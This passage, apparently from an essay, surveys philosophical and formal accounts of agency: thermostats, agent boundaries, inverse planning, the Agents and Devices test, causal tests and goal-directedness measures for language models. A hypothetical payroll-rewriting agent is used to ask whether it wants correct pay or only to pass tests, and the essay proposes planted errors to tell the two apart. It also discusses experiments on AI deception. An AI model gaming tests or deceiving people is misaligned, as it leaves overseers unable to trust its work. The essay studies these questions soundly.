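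For goals, this seems false. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 23 degrees, a working thermostat will start heating the room to 23, while the broken one will carry on as before. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees tells us only that its output never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues make the same point about a goal that values every outcome equally. Attributing such a goal to something leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no real predictions. They call something a "non-trivial agent" only if its rule for choosing actions changes in at least some circumstances. Even a working thermostat seems to fail this standard, since it follows the same rule whether or not the heater works.

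They also prove a limit on redescription. Suppose every part of a system follows a rule that stays the same however the rest of the system changes. Then no higher-level description that meets their conditions can combine those parts into a non-trivial agent, provided it distinguishes the different inputs to which the parts respond. A description that lumps those inputs together can make a fixed rule seem to change. For example, a lamp with a light sensor always follows the same rule, but if we record only the time and not how dark it is, the lamp will seem to have one rule for six o'clock in December and another for six o'clock in June. Poorly chosen variables can therefore make an agent appear as well as hide one. In the lamp's case, we can discover the error by measuring the light.

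We may want more from a frame than prediction. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting behaviour by the intentional stance is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. A zookeeper might predict a chimpanzee's movements best by treating it as a single agent, while a neuroscientist studying its tremor does better by treating one circuit in its brain separately. They use different frames because they have different questions, but the answers still depend on facts about the chimpanzee.

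### Where an agent ends

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the hardest choice to defend as more than a convenience. One participant in the discussion under *We are confused about agency* claims there is no evidence that agents are physically separate from their surroundings. On this view, the separation exists only in our model of the world, and people get confused about agency because they look for the separation in the world itself.

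Another participant objects that this argument would also mean there is no real difference between a chair and the floor. The chemical bonds within the chair are much stronger than any between the chair and the floor. Similarly, far more information flows within the brain of each person in the argument than passes between the two of them in forum comments. Any sufficiently detailed description of the world has to include these differences.

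The first participant answers that we can know about such gaps only through a model, and that we can't consider a world without models except by modelling it. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the gaps depend on our models. We can't describe the far side of the moon without language, yet it had craters before anyone could speak. The argument also applies as much to chairs as to cats, so it is no special reason to doubt that agents are real. The first participant recommends treating separation as real because this improves predictions, and claims only that we can't know whether it exists independently of our models.

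However, the reply doesn't show that each agent has one true boundary. Bond strength puts the stick outside the person who holds it, but information flow might put it inside while she is feeling her way across the room, because she learns about the floor through it. Each measure has an observer-independent answer, but we still have to choose between the measures, and the choice depends on the question. We should include the stick to predict whether she will trip over a stool, but we can leave it out to predict when she will get hungry.

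*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which engineers decide where the boundary goes. A language model produces text, including plans and requests to use tools. A separate program carries out the requests, stores memories, and decides when to stop or try again. The same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how engineers build this program. The model and program together may recover from mistakes when the model alone does not, so whether "the system" recovers can depend on which system we mean.

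### Whether agency is a natural kind

Even if agency isn't arbitrary, it might be a category that people constructed for their own purposes. SJ_Beard defends this view in a 2026 forum post, *Agency is not a natural kind*. On SJ_Beard's account, a natural kind reflects how the world is rather than what interests us. Either a clear boundary separates its members from everything else, or they all share a clear property to some degree. Gold is a standard example, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does.

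SJ_Beard compares agency to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit thought that a person's identity over time isn't a further fact beyond facts such as how her memories and intentions at one time connect with those at another. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of a woman's brain into two new bodies, and both patients wake up with her memories. Once we know everything about their brains and minds, Parfit thought, there is nothing left to discover about which of them is her. Likewise, when we ask whether a system is an agent, we want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them. "Agent" is a convenient summary of such facts for people, but it could mislead us about AI systems, in which the facts may not occur together in the same way.

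This is a good reason for caution with unfamiliar systems, but not for thinking that agency is unreal. Parfit didn't deny that people exist or that they usually continue to exist from one day to the next. If agency consists in facts about how a system senses, decides and acts, it is as real as those facts. The post's examples of useful constructs include money, weeds and temperature. We count a plant as a weed because we don't want it in the garden, but the temperature of a gas depends on how fast its molecules are moving. Agency could be a useful construct in either sense.

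One commenter objected that agency might be as much a natural kind as various other concepts in biology. On a view the commenter traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in our best scientific account of the world. Requiring sharp boundaries might be too strict, since that would exclude many biological categories, including species, because one species can turn into another over thousands of generations without a clear dividing line. SJ_Beard partly concedes this, saying that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, because our interests help determine which boundaries we consider clear.

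Usefulness alone would be too weak a standard for attributing agency. SJ_Beard recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice may have prevented accidents, but uranium doesn't try to do anything. Quine's standard can exclude uranium, because physicists predict a chain reaction without attributing desires to it.

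It may be a mistake to look for a sharp boundary. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which takes many forms and uses many mechanisms but has some common principles, such as evolution. A participant in the discussion calls agents an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning. Clusters have unclear edges, but it can still be a fact about the world that certain properties tend to occur together. Researchers would have to find out whether the properties of agents occur together outside the animals we know best.

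### Kinds of agent as modelling strategies

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, proposes comparing the ways scientists model agents instead of looking for the properties that make something an agent. Like Dennett, Hallgren treats attributing memory or a goal to a system as a compact way of describing its behaviour, which we should judge by how well it predicts that behaviour.

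The main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers cut that route, it finds the next best one. Hallgren describes how four fields might model the slime mould.

| Field | Model | Is it an agent? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | A network of feedback loops | Minimally | No learning from one trial to the next |
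| Cognitive science | Reactions to local chemicals | No | No memory of earlier mazes |
| Developmental biology | Regions that sense food and coordinate | Yes | Flexible responses to new disturbances |
| Computer science | A search spread across many tubes | Not a true one | Solution time depends on the size of the network |

The control theorist's model shows how little a goal may amount to. Let ρᵢ be the density of living material in tube *i*, and ρᵢ* its target density, which depends on the food available:

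dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term moves each tube's density toward its target, and the second evens out differences in density between connected tubes. The constants α and β set the strength of each effect. The goal appears only as the number ρᵢ*, and the model needs no memory beyond the current densities.

Hallgren says that the fields' strategies are not arbitrary, because each developed in response to particular problems. Engineers, for example, needed simple ways to keep machines stable, whereas psychologists had to explain how people use past experience. Yet Hallgren also concludes that when we model agency, we apply these strategies rather than discover inherent properties. That doesn't follow if the strategies succeed or fail because of the properties of the system being modelled.

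The table contains two kinds of disagreement. The control theorist and the cognitive scientist disagree about whether the slime mould is an agent, but they predict almost the same behaviour in a second maze, so they may disagree only about how to use the word "agent". The developmental biologist expects the slime mould to cope with disturbances that simple feedback couldn't handle, which is a disagreement about the slime mould itself. Researchers could test this by blocking several routes in a new pattern and comparing its behaviour with the feedback equation's prediction. They would still have to choose which routes to block and what to measure, but the slime mould's response could prove either side wrong.

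## Formal tests that tell agents from other systems

To test whether a slime mould does more than follow local feedback, a biologist has to work out what each model predicts before she blocks a route. Several research groups have turned such comparisons into calculations. Some of their tests use only the path a system takes, while others require changing the effects of its actions.

### Working backwards from a path to a goal

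A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand and started on the next, or she may just be behaving erratically. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat the problem of explaining her behaviour as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out a path, whereas an observer sees the path and has to work out the goal. She can do this with Bayes' rule:

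P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the path, and P(path | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to take that path. Multiplying the two for each possible goal, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the probability of each goal after seeing the path. To calculate P(path | goal), Baker and colleagues assumed that every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and that the agent usually, but not always, takes the route with the smallest total penalty.

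Three experiments compared this model with people's judgments. Participants watched a dot cross a small maze with a wall in the middle. In the first two experiments, the maze contained three marked goals, A, B and C. If the wall had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, participants thought it less likely to be heading for B, because the gap offered a shorter way there. They drew this conclusion from a path the dot didn't take, much as infants do when they expect a detour only if something is in the way.

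Baker and colleagues tested versions of the model with different assumptions about goals, along with a simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved toward. The table gives the correlation between each version's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Goal with a stop on the way | Latest heading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal partway through | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
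| Judge an earlier goal afterwards | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a path from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model on the first task, so a high correlation there is weak evidence that people reason about plans. The last task is much more informative. Participants saw a dot reach its goal by an indirect route, sometimes from several starting points, and had to predict its route from a new starting point. They expected another detour if the earlier ones all passed through the same place and were too long to be accidents. The simple rule couldn't predict this because it uses only the latest move.

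No version did best on all three tasks, but in each experiment the version that best matched people's judgments also best explained the dots' movements. This makes it less likely that the researchers simply found a version to fit each set of judgments. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to several agents, so that a model could infer whether one was helping or hindering another.

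Baker and colleagues point out that people might do this by applying a theory of how agents behave, or by running their own planning abilities in reverse. The second method can give the right answer even though it sounds like projection, as when someone guesses a friend's route by imagining the walk.

However, the experiments don't show how people recognise an agent, because the instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. To find out whether something has a goal, an observer must compare the best explanation that mentions a goal with explanations that don't.

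### A triangle that follows a disc

Suppose a triangle makes six moves, each one square up, down, left or right, while a disc moves around ahead of it. Each move takes the triangle toward the disc. It keeps its heading on three of the moves and turns on the other three.

An observer considers two models. In the drift model, the triangle keeps its heading with probability 0.7 and moves in each of the other directions with probability 0.1. In the pursuit model, it moves toward the disc with probability 0.85 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.05. The probability of the whole path under each model is:

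P(path | drift) = 0.7³ × 0.1³ = 0.000343

P(path | pursuit) = 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.377

The path is about 1,100 times as likely if the triangle is pursuing the disc as if it is drifting. If the observer started with odds of 1 to 99 in favor of pursuit, the odds are now about 11 to 1. Most of the change comes from the turns, each of which multiplies the odds by 8.5. A move straight ahead multiplies them by only about 1.2, because a drifting triangle would probably have gone straight ahead too.

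A more sceptical observer might start with odds of 1 to 9,999. After the same six moves, she would still think pursuit unlikely, at about 1 to 9. Six more moves like those would bring her to about 120 to 1 in favour. The observers choose their starting odds and the models they compare, but they don't choose how the triangle moves. Once they agree on the two models, they must also agree on how much the moves should change their odds, whatever the triangle looks like to them.

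### Romeo and the iron filings

A magnet could produce the same path. Suppose the disc is magnetic, the triangle is iron, and the attraction also gives each move toward the disc a probability of 0.85. The path is then as likely under the magnet model as under the pursuit model, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Observing more moves in the open won't distinguish the models, because both assign those moves the same probabilities. The calculation has shown that something draws the triangle to the disc, but not that the triangle has a goal.

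William James described a way to tell agents from other systems in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and never go around it. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly, but if a wall stands between them, he soon finds a way over or around it. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, whereas the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing gets in the way. Heider later called a similar cue to intention "equifinality", which Baker and colleagues describe as the same effect appearing across different situations.

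Suppose the disc stops behind a wall. The triangle turns left and makes four moves along the wall, none of which shortens the straight-line distance to the disc. A planner taking the shortest way around would make each of these moves with probability 0.85. A magnetic triangle would most likely stay pressed against the wall, so it would make each move with probability 0.05. Each move is therefore 17 times as probable under the planner model as under the magnet model, and the four moves together are 17⁴ = 83,521 times as probable.

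The table shows the results if the observer assigns prior probabilities of 99 per cent to drift and 0.5 per cent each to the magnet and the planner.

| | Drift | Magnet | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the triangle moves | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| After six moves in the open | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| After four moves along the wall | 1% | Less than 0.01% | 99% |

The observer can still be wrong if the true explanation isn't on her list. A triangle might follow the rule "go toward the disc, and if something blocks the way, turn left and follow its edge". A triangle that follows this rule never compares routes, but the rule gives the four moves along the wall the same probability as planning does. She could tell it from a planner by building a wall that is much shorter on the right.

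She might then think of a more complicated rule and need another wall to test it. No single obstacle can rule out every alternative to planning. But a rule that takes the triangle the right way around every wall she can devise, including new ones, is hard to distinguish from a method of planning. By then it may not matter whether we call it a rule, since the triangle does steer toward the disc.

### Agents and devices

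Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned such comparisons into a general test. A device, in their sense, responds to its inputs according to a rule, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. The test compares all the agents an observer has in mind with all the devices she has in mind. If she starts by thinking the two equally likely, then:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)]

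P(path | agents) averages the probability of the path over possible goals, and P(path | devices) averages it over possible rules. Averaging prevents a class of explanations from being favored just because one of its members fits the path. A class that could explain almost any path has to spread its probability over all of them, so observing any one of them gives it little support.

To try out the test, Orseau and colleagues used a triangle in a simple maze with balloons of four colours. A device chose its next move according to its last move and what was in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 280 trillion different rules. An agent had one of only four goals, to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, and sometimes made mistakes. Their results imply roughly these odds:

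| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there, and the longer path gave the agent model more chances to gain an advantage. The result for random movement shows a weakness of the test, which must classify a triangle as one or the other even when it moves at random and fits neither description well.

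In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change its mind. The path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if agents could switch goals, but a device by about a trillion to 1 if each agent had to keep the same goal. Only the observer's idea of what agents are like had changed, which fits the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. But allowing agents to switch goals is the better assumption, because people and other animals do change their minds, and an observer who excludes this possibility will make worse predictions about them.

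Orseau and colleagues also discuss Dennett's examples. We can predict a falling stone more easily from Newton's laws than from its supposed desire to reach the ground, because that desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without looking ahead. In that sense it only reacts, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the numbers that determine its reactions.

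An observer could try considering every device that a computer program can describe, instead of choosing a short list. She could give each device a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, so that shorter programs count for more. But some of these programs contain a planner, so whenever we can describe something as an agent, we can also describe it as a device with a planner inside. The second description is longer only by the length of the planner. The advantage of calling something an agent therefore has a limit, however long we watch it.

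Orseau and colleagues consider reducing the prior probability of programs that take a long time to run, since planning is slow. That creates the opposite problem, because the agent description isn't penalized for the time planning takes, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by lowering the prior probability of goals, for example by counting each goal's length twice. These adjustments are reasonable, but someone has to choose them before observing the triangle.

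### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues object that tests of this kind are based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A test based only on actual behaviour could misclassify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water.

This seems a little unfair to Orseau and colleagues, who would also consider the simpler explanation that rocks stay where they are. But the objection does apply to the triangle and the magnet, because watching something move in the open, for however long, can't show whether it is a planner or a piece of iron. Kenton and colleagues add that we can't usefully shorten the description of a very simple choice. If a system only ever goes left or right, describing its whole behaviour may take only one bit, whether or not the description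 includes a goal.

Their own test identifies an agent by whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is:

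Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also start going left if the cheese usually stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. If it keeps going right whatever the experimenters change, it is behaving more like the rock.

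The same method can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenters make it so the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If it simply liked being on the right, it would still have a reason to adjust.

The mouse has to be able to find out about these changes, for example by repeating the task until it learns the new arrangement. If the experimenters moved the cheese once without warning, even the cleverest mouse would go the wrong way. An observer must therefore decide how long to wait for a system to adapt, and what to count as part of the system. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't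 an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat.

They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained program usually follows a fixed policy, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, though training with those effects would have produced a different policy. The "wolf" in the chasing experiments would presumably fail the test for the same reason. If someone reversed its controls, it would keep running away from the cursor. A single bacterium might fail too. If tumbling no longer changed its direction, it would probably keep tumbling, although natural selection might favour another way of finding food over many generations.

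These results are surprising if we think a swimming bacterium steers by its own activity. The causal test may detect the more demanding ability to learn new means to an end. An animal could have a real goal but only one way of pursuing it. But Kenton and colleagues are right that much of the apparent purpose in simple systems comes from whatever made them.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available action, however the experimenters change the situation. Another is that only agents' decision rules change because of what their actions will lead to. People don't meet the first assumption, and the second includes much of the definition of agency that the test relies on. The proof therefore shows that the procedure can find systems that fit this definition, but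 not that the definition is correct.

The observer chooses the variables, the ways of changing them and how much of a system's history to include, but those choices don't determine how the system behaves, such as whether a mouse goes left after the cheese moves.

### Many goals for one system

An observer who looks for a goal in a system can always find one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) represent a goal and a set of beliefs together as an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success signal. A system fits the description if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of receiving that signal at least once there. The imaginary environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs an observer attributes to the system.

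Every system trivially fits at least one such description, just as a reward that is always zero fits all possible behaviour. McGregor and colleagues also proved that a system's behaviour is uniquely best in some environment exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

The proof starts with a system that, in some situation, chooses at random between left and right. If the system does as well as possible, always going left in that situation must do just as well, so choosing at random isn't the only best behaviour. If a system is deterministic, though, we can invent an environment in which doing anything else immediately removes all chance of success. For example, a rock that stays still is ideally suited to an environment in which moving guarantees failure.

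Any deterministic behaviour can be the best way to reach some goal, so there is no special way of behaving that gives agents away. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their work calls into question whether we can distinguish agents from other systems in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

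Bayes' rule provides a partial answer. With four possible moves each time, the triangle's first six moves could have followed any of 4⁶ = 4,096 paths, and for each path we can invent the goal of following exactly that path. One of these goals fits the observed path perfectly, but if we consider them all equally likely beforehand, its prior probability is only 1/4,096, or about 0.000244. The path was more likely than that under the drift model, at 0.000343, and far more likely if the triangle's goal was to reach the disc. So a goal made up to fit the path explains it no better than a list of the moves would.

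This answer depends on giving simple goals a higher prior probability than contrived ones. McGregor and colleagues accept that some attributions of goals must be better than others, but their framework has no way to rank them, which they list as a limitation. They suspect the solution involves limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

A problem about a forgetful driver shows how limits on memory matter. The driver needs to take the second exit from a road, but when he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit, and if he always drives on, he misses both. In this simple version, his best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of leaving at the second. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely best for a driver with a poor memory, but never for one without such limits.

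McGregor and colleagues also found that a system's behaviour may fit more than one set of beliefs. For example, a system might have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters a room where pressing button A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters an identical-looking room where only button B would bring success. A system that wants to succeed at least once should press B. A second success would gain it nothing, so it can act as if it were certainly in the second room.

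We could therefore say that the system believes it is in the second room, even though it is probably in the first, or that it knows the odds but doesn't care about a second success. Both descriptions predict that it will press B. For Dennett, there might be no fact about which is right unless some other behaviour could separate them, whereas Fodor would want to look inside the system.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, examines a system's internal state rather than measuring how much a description in terms of goals improves our predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must choose its actions without seeing everything that matters. Biehl and Virgo check whether the changes in a system's internal state are consistent with its having certain beliefs, updating them as it receives information,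 and acting in the best way for a certain goal. For a given model of the system and a given problem, this check has a definite answer in principle.

Testing a description against a system's internal states is more demanding than matching its outward behaviour, but the observer still has to propose the problem. McGregor and colleagues note that in related work on interpreting a system's states as beliefs, the mathematical conditions were fairly weak and the interpretations weren't unique. Examining internal states can therefore rule out some descriptions and still leave more than one.

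### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

The worked example gave odds that the triangle had a goal, but a system can also pursue a goal more or less consistently. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of this consistency in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Roughly, it is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it tends to choose what serves a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

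The triangle has four possible moves, so a random guess gives each a probability of 0.25. Suppose one move always serves the goal and the other three are equally useless. If the triangle chooses the useful move 85 per cent of the time, the average gain in bits per move is:

0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.25) + 0.15 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 1.15

A triangle that always chose the useful move would score 2 bits, and one that moved at random would score 0. We have to choose a goal, or a set of possible goals, before we can calculate a score. The score then depends on both what the triangle does and where we watch it. In the open, an iron triangle drawn to a magnet would get the same score for approaching the disc as a triangle that planned its route, and only an obstacle would make their scores differ.

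A system that scores low on a task may not be pursuing the goal, or it may lack the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as how fully a language model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal. They estimate those abilities from smaller tasks, then compare the estimates with the model's performance on tasks that combine the abilities. Most models they tested did worse than the estimates suggested they could, and adding encouragement to the instructions made only a moderate difference.

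On this measure, a weak chess player trying her hardest is more goal-directed than a grandmaster who isn't paying attention, even though the grandmaster wins. Whether that is the right result depends on what we want to know. Someone choosing an opponent cares who wins, but the weaker player's moves may be better evidence of what she is trying to do.

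## How agency is recognised in AI systems

Unlike a moving triangle, a chatbot can produce sentences about what it wants, such as "I'd like to try another approach." But most chatbots run on large language models, networks that learn from huge amounts of human writing to predict what comes next, and people often write about their wishes. So we would expect a chatbot to produce such sentences whether or not it has any goals.

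### What makes people treat a machine as an agent

Psychologists often study how people recognise agency by asking them to rate the minds of different entities. In 2007, Gray and colleagues popularised this method with a survey about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. People's answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel). In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems. On average, they rated the AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so people may blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind.

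*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes an experiment with ChatGPT that the sociologists Anicker and Flaßhoff published in 2024. A questionnaire afterwards showed that some participants took the chatbot for an agent and others didn't. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film of moving shapes gave much more uniform answers, and nearly all of them described the actions of animate beings even without special instructions. However, Heider and Simmel asked them what happened, not whether the shapes were agents. Most of the women would presumably have said no to the second question.

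People may also treat a chatbot differently from how they describe it. *Tool, Assistant, or Partner?* reports that most students call ChatGPT a tool or an assistant when they think about it, but that the way they use it suggests they partly treat it as a partner. This resembles seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal while knowing that they are equal. It might also be habit, since someone who has typed "please" to people for years may type it to a chatbot too. DIID's *Large Language Models as communicative actors* describes a project led by Anicker to develop measures of both explicit and implicit attribution of agency. The project, which runs until March 2028, will also test whether a chatbot has more influence on people who attribute agency to it.

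For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month, about 75 hours in all. The researchers had given Day motives for its conversations but didn't tell the participants at first. Day seemed more intentional when it kept asking questions. In later interviews, the researchers gradually revealed Day's instructions, and some participants felt disenchanted.

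Participants who suspected that Day had an agenda were right in one respect, because the researchers had written one for it, just as Heider had planned for the large triangle to be a bully. But Day could pursue its agenda by responding to what people said, whereas the triangle repeats the same movements whatever the viewer does. The small triangle still seems to flee after we learn how Heider and Simmel made the film, so the participants' disenchantment suggests that, for some people, a chatbot's apparent intentions may be closer to a judgment than to a visual illusion. However, a study of 22 people is weak evidence for this.

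Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, cites a 2024 pilot study in which people understood a humanoid robot better when researchers made its workings transparent, but also thought it less autonomous. This doesn't show that the better-informed people were right about its autonomy. Describing every signal in a woman's brain as she reached for her coffee might also make her seem less of an agent, even though her action would be the same.

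### Agency as a licence

Timaite and Castelle think researchers should study how people ascribe agency to machines instead of looking for agency inside them. They argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes other things, in social life, rather than a property that a system has more or less of. They draw on *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024), which describes agency as a licence to act that society grants.

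Timaite and Castelle adopt an account from linguistic anthropology in which agency involves both flexibility and accountability. A flexible agent controls its behaviour, designs it to achieve something, and anticipates how others will react. Others can praise or blame an accountable agent, recognise its right to act, and hold it to its duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent or of autonomy from AI research in the 1990s. All six required control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. He thought an agent that benefits from another's help might owe something in return.

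Some writers suggest that people who use AI agents ask themselves whether they would blame the system for a failure, expect it to answer for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one back. They think that if these questions sound absurd, we haven't yet given the system the status of an agent. They also warn that companies have a reason to call their products agents, because the word can shift blame from the company to the product.

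There is good reason to study who uses the word "agency" and why. But a social licence to act is different from the capacity to steer toward a goal. People don't expect a cat to repay a favour, yet it can find its way around a closed door. People who lived under slavery could plan an escape even where the law did not recognise them as persons. These examples show that agency, in the sense used here, does not require a social licence, which depends on observers as a banknote's value does.

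Timaite and Castelle criticise experiments on whether AI systems deceive people. In some, researchers tell a language model that it wants to achieve something, then treat its output as evidence of an intention. Timaite and Castelle argue that the models are agents only for the researchers who ascribe such qualities to them. But if agency were only ascription, the researchers couldn't be wrong to find it. The criticism works better as a point about evidence. If a model deceives people only when its instructions give it a reason to, the experiment shows that it follows instructions. Researchers need to run the experiment without those instructions to find out whether the model has any tendency of its own to deceive.

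### Three days on a payroll program

Suppose a company wants to rewrite its old payroll program in a modern programming language without changing anyone's pay. It gives the job to a language model that can edit files and run programs. A separate program carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so every few hours the system saves notes and continues from them. The system also hands parts of the job to other copies of the model.

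On the second day, a piece of outside software that the system needs becomes unavailable, and the system writes a replacement. By the end of the third day, the new program passes all the company's tests. An engineer reading the log finds the sentence "I want to make sure nobody is underpaid."

Someone who thinks observers project agency onto AI systems would study the engineers who judge them. Researchers could show one group of engineers a system's full log and another group the same commands without the first-person comments. If only the first group called the system an agent, the way it writes would explain their judgment better than the work it does. Researchers could also ask whom the engineers would blame for a mistake in someone's pay. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) investigates similar judgments about AI systems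 that are one link in a chain of events that causes harm.

On the strong version of this view, attributing agency to the system is always a mistake, and so is attributing it to the engineer. If agency is a licence, the engineer is wrong to treat the system as answerable when nobody else does. Neither version helps the company predict what the system will do if something else becomes unavailable.

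On the pattern view, that prediction is what matters. If we assume that the system wants everyone's pay to be right, we can predict that it will look for a way around the missing software. But we would predict the same if it only wanted to pass the tests. To distinguish these goals, the engineer could plant ten errors in the old program that would each make someone's pay wrong but that no test detects. Suppose a system that wanted everyone's pay to be right would fix each error with probability 0.8, while one that wanted only to pass the tests would fix each with probability 0.1. Fixing exactly two of the ten would then be about 2,600 times as likely for a system that wanted only to pass the tests.

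The engineer would also need to check that the system can recognise such errors when asked to look for them, since it might have failed because it lacked the ability. If it can, the sentence about underpaid employees has misled her. A defender of the pattern view would say that she was wrong about the system's goal, though she may have been right that it had one. Refusing to attribute any goal would also be a mistake if it left her unable to predict that the system would replace the missing software.

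On the organisational account, whether a system is an agent depends on whose goal it pursues and what keeps it going. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to language models and concludes that a model doesn't produce itself or generate its own norms, and is only partly the source of its interactions with its environment. The payroll system comes closer to meeting the last condition than a chatbot that waits for each message. But if it gets someone's pay wrong, the employee and the company suffer, while the system has nothing at stake. On this account, it would therefore be a mistake to say that the system was desperate to finish on time.

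Suppose instead that the system could keep running only by finding paid work and buying its own computing time. Its survival would then depend on what it did, somewhat as a bacterium's does. Defenders of the organisational account could still say that, unlike a bacterium, it doesn't make its own parts. That difference seems to matter more to whether the system is alive than to whether it steers toward a goal.

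On frame-relative accounts, we have to say which system we mean. The model is a file of numbers that doesn't change during the three days, and it may be answering thousands of unrelated requests at the same time. The running process includes the notes, the files and the list of remaining tasks. If the company switched to a different model on the third morning, the new one could probably continue from the notes. If the company instead kept the same model but deleted the notes, the files and the original request, nothing would direct the model to work on payroll. So the goal of rewriting the program belongs more to the running process than to the model.

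The group of copies might be the best unit for explaining how the system divided the work. *The material agency of a large language model* (2025) considers a much larger network of human workers, technology companies and other things. That network may be the right unit for asking who is responsible, but it is less useful for predicting the next edit to a file. It is a mistake to credit one unit with what another did, such as saying that the model learned the company's rules in three days when the rules were only in the notes.

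### Why goals might carry over

Some people who argue that AI is dangerous predict that a system will one day pursue a harmful goal in a way nobody has seen before. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that Dennett's intentional stance can't support such a prediction by itself. He was responding to an online post that used the stance to explain what we mean by agency.

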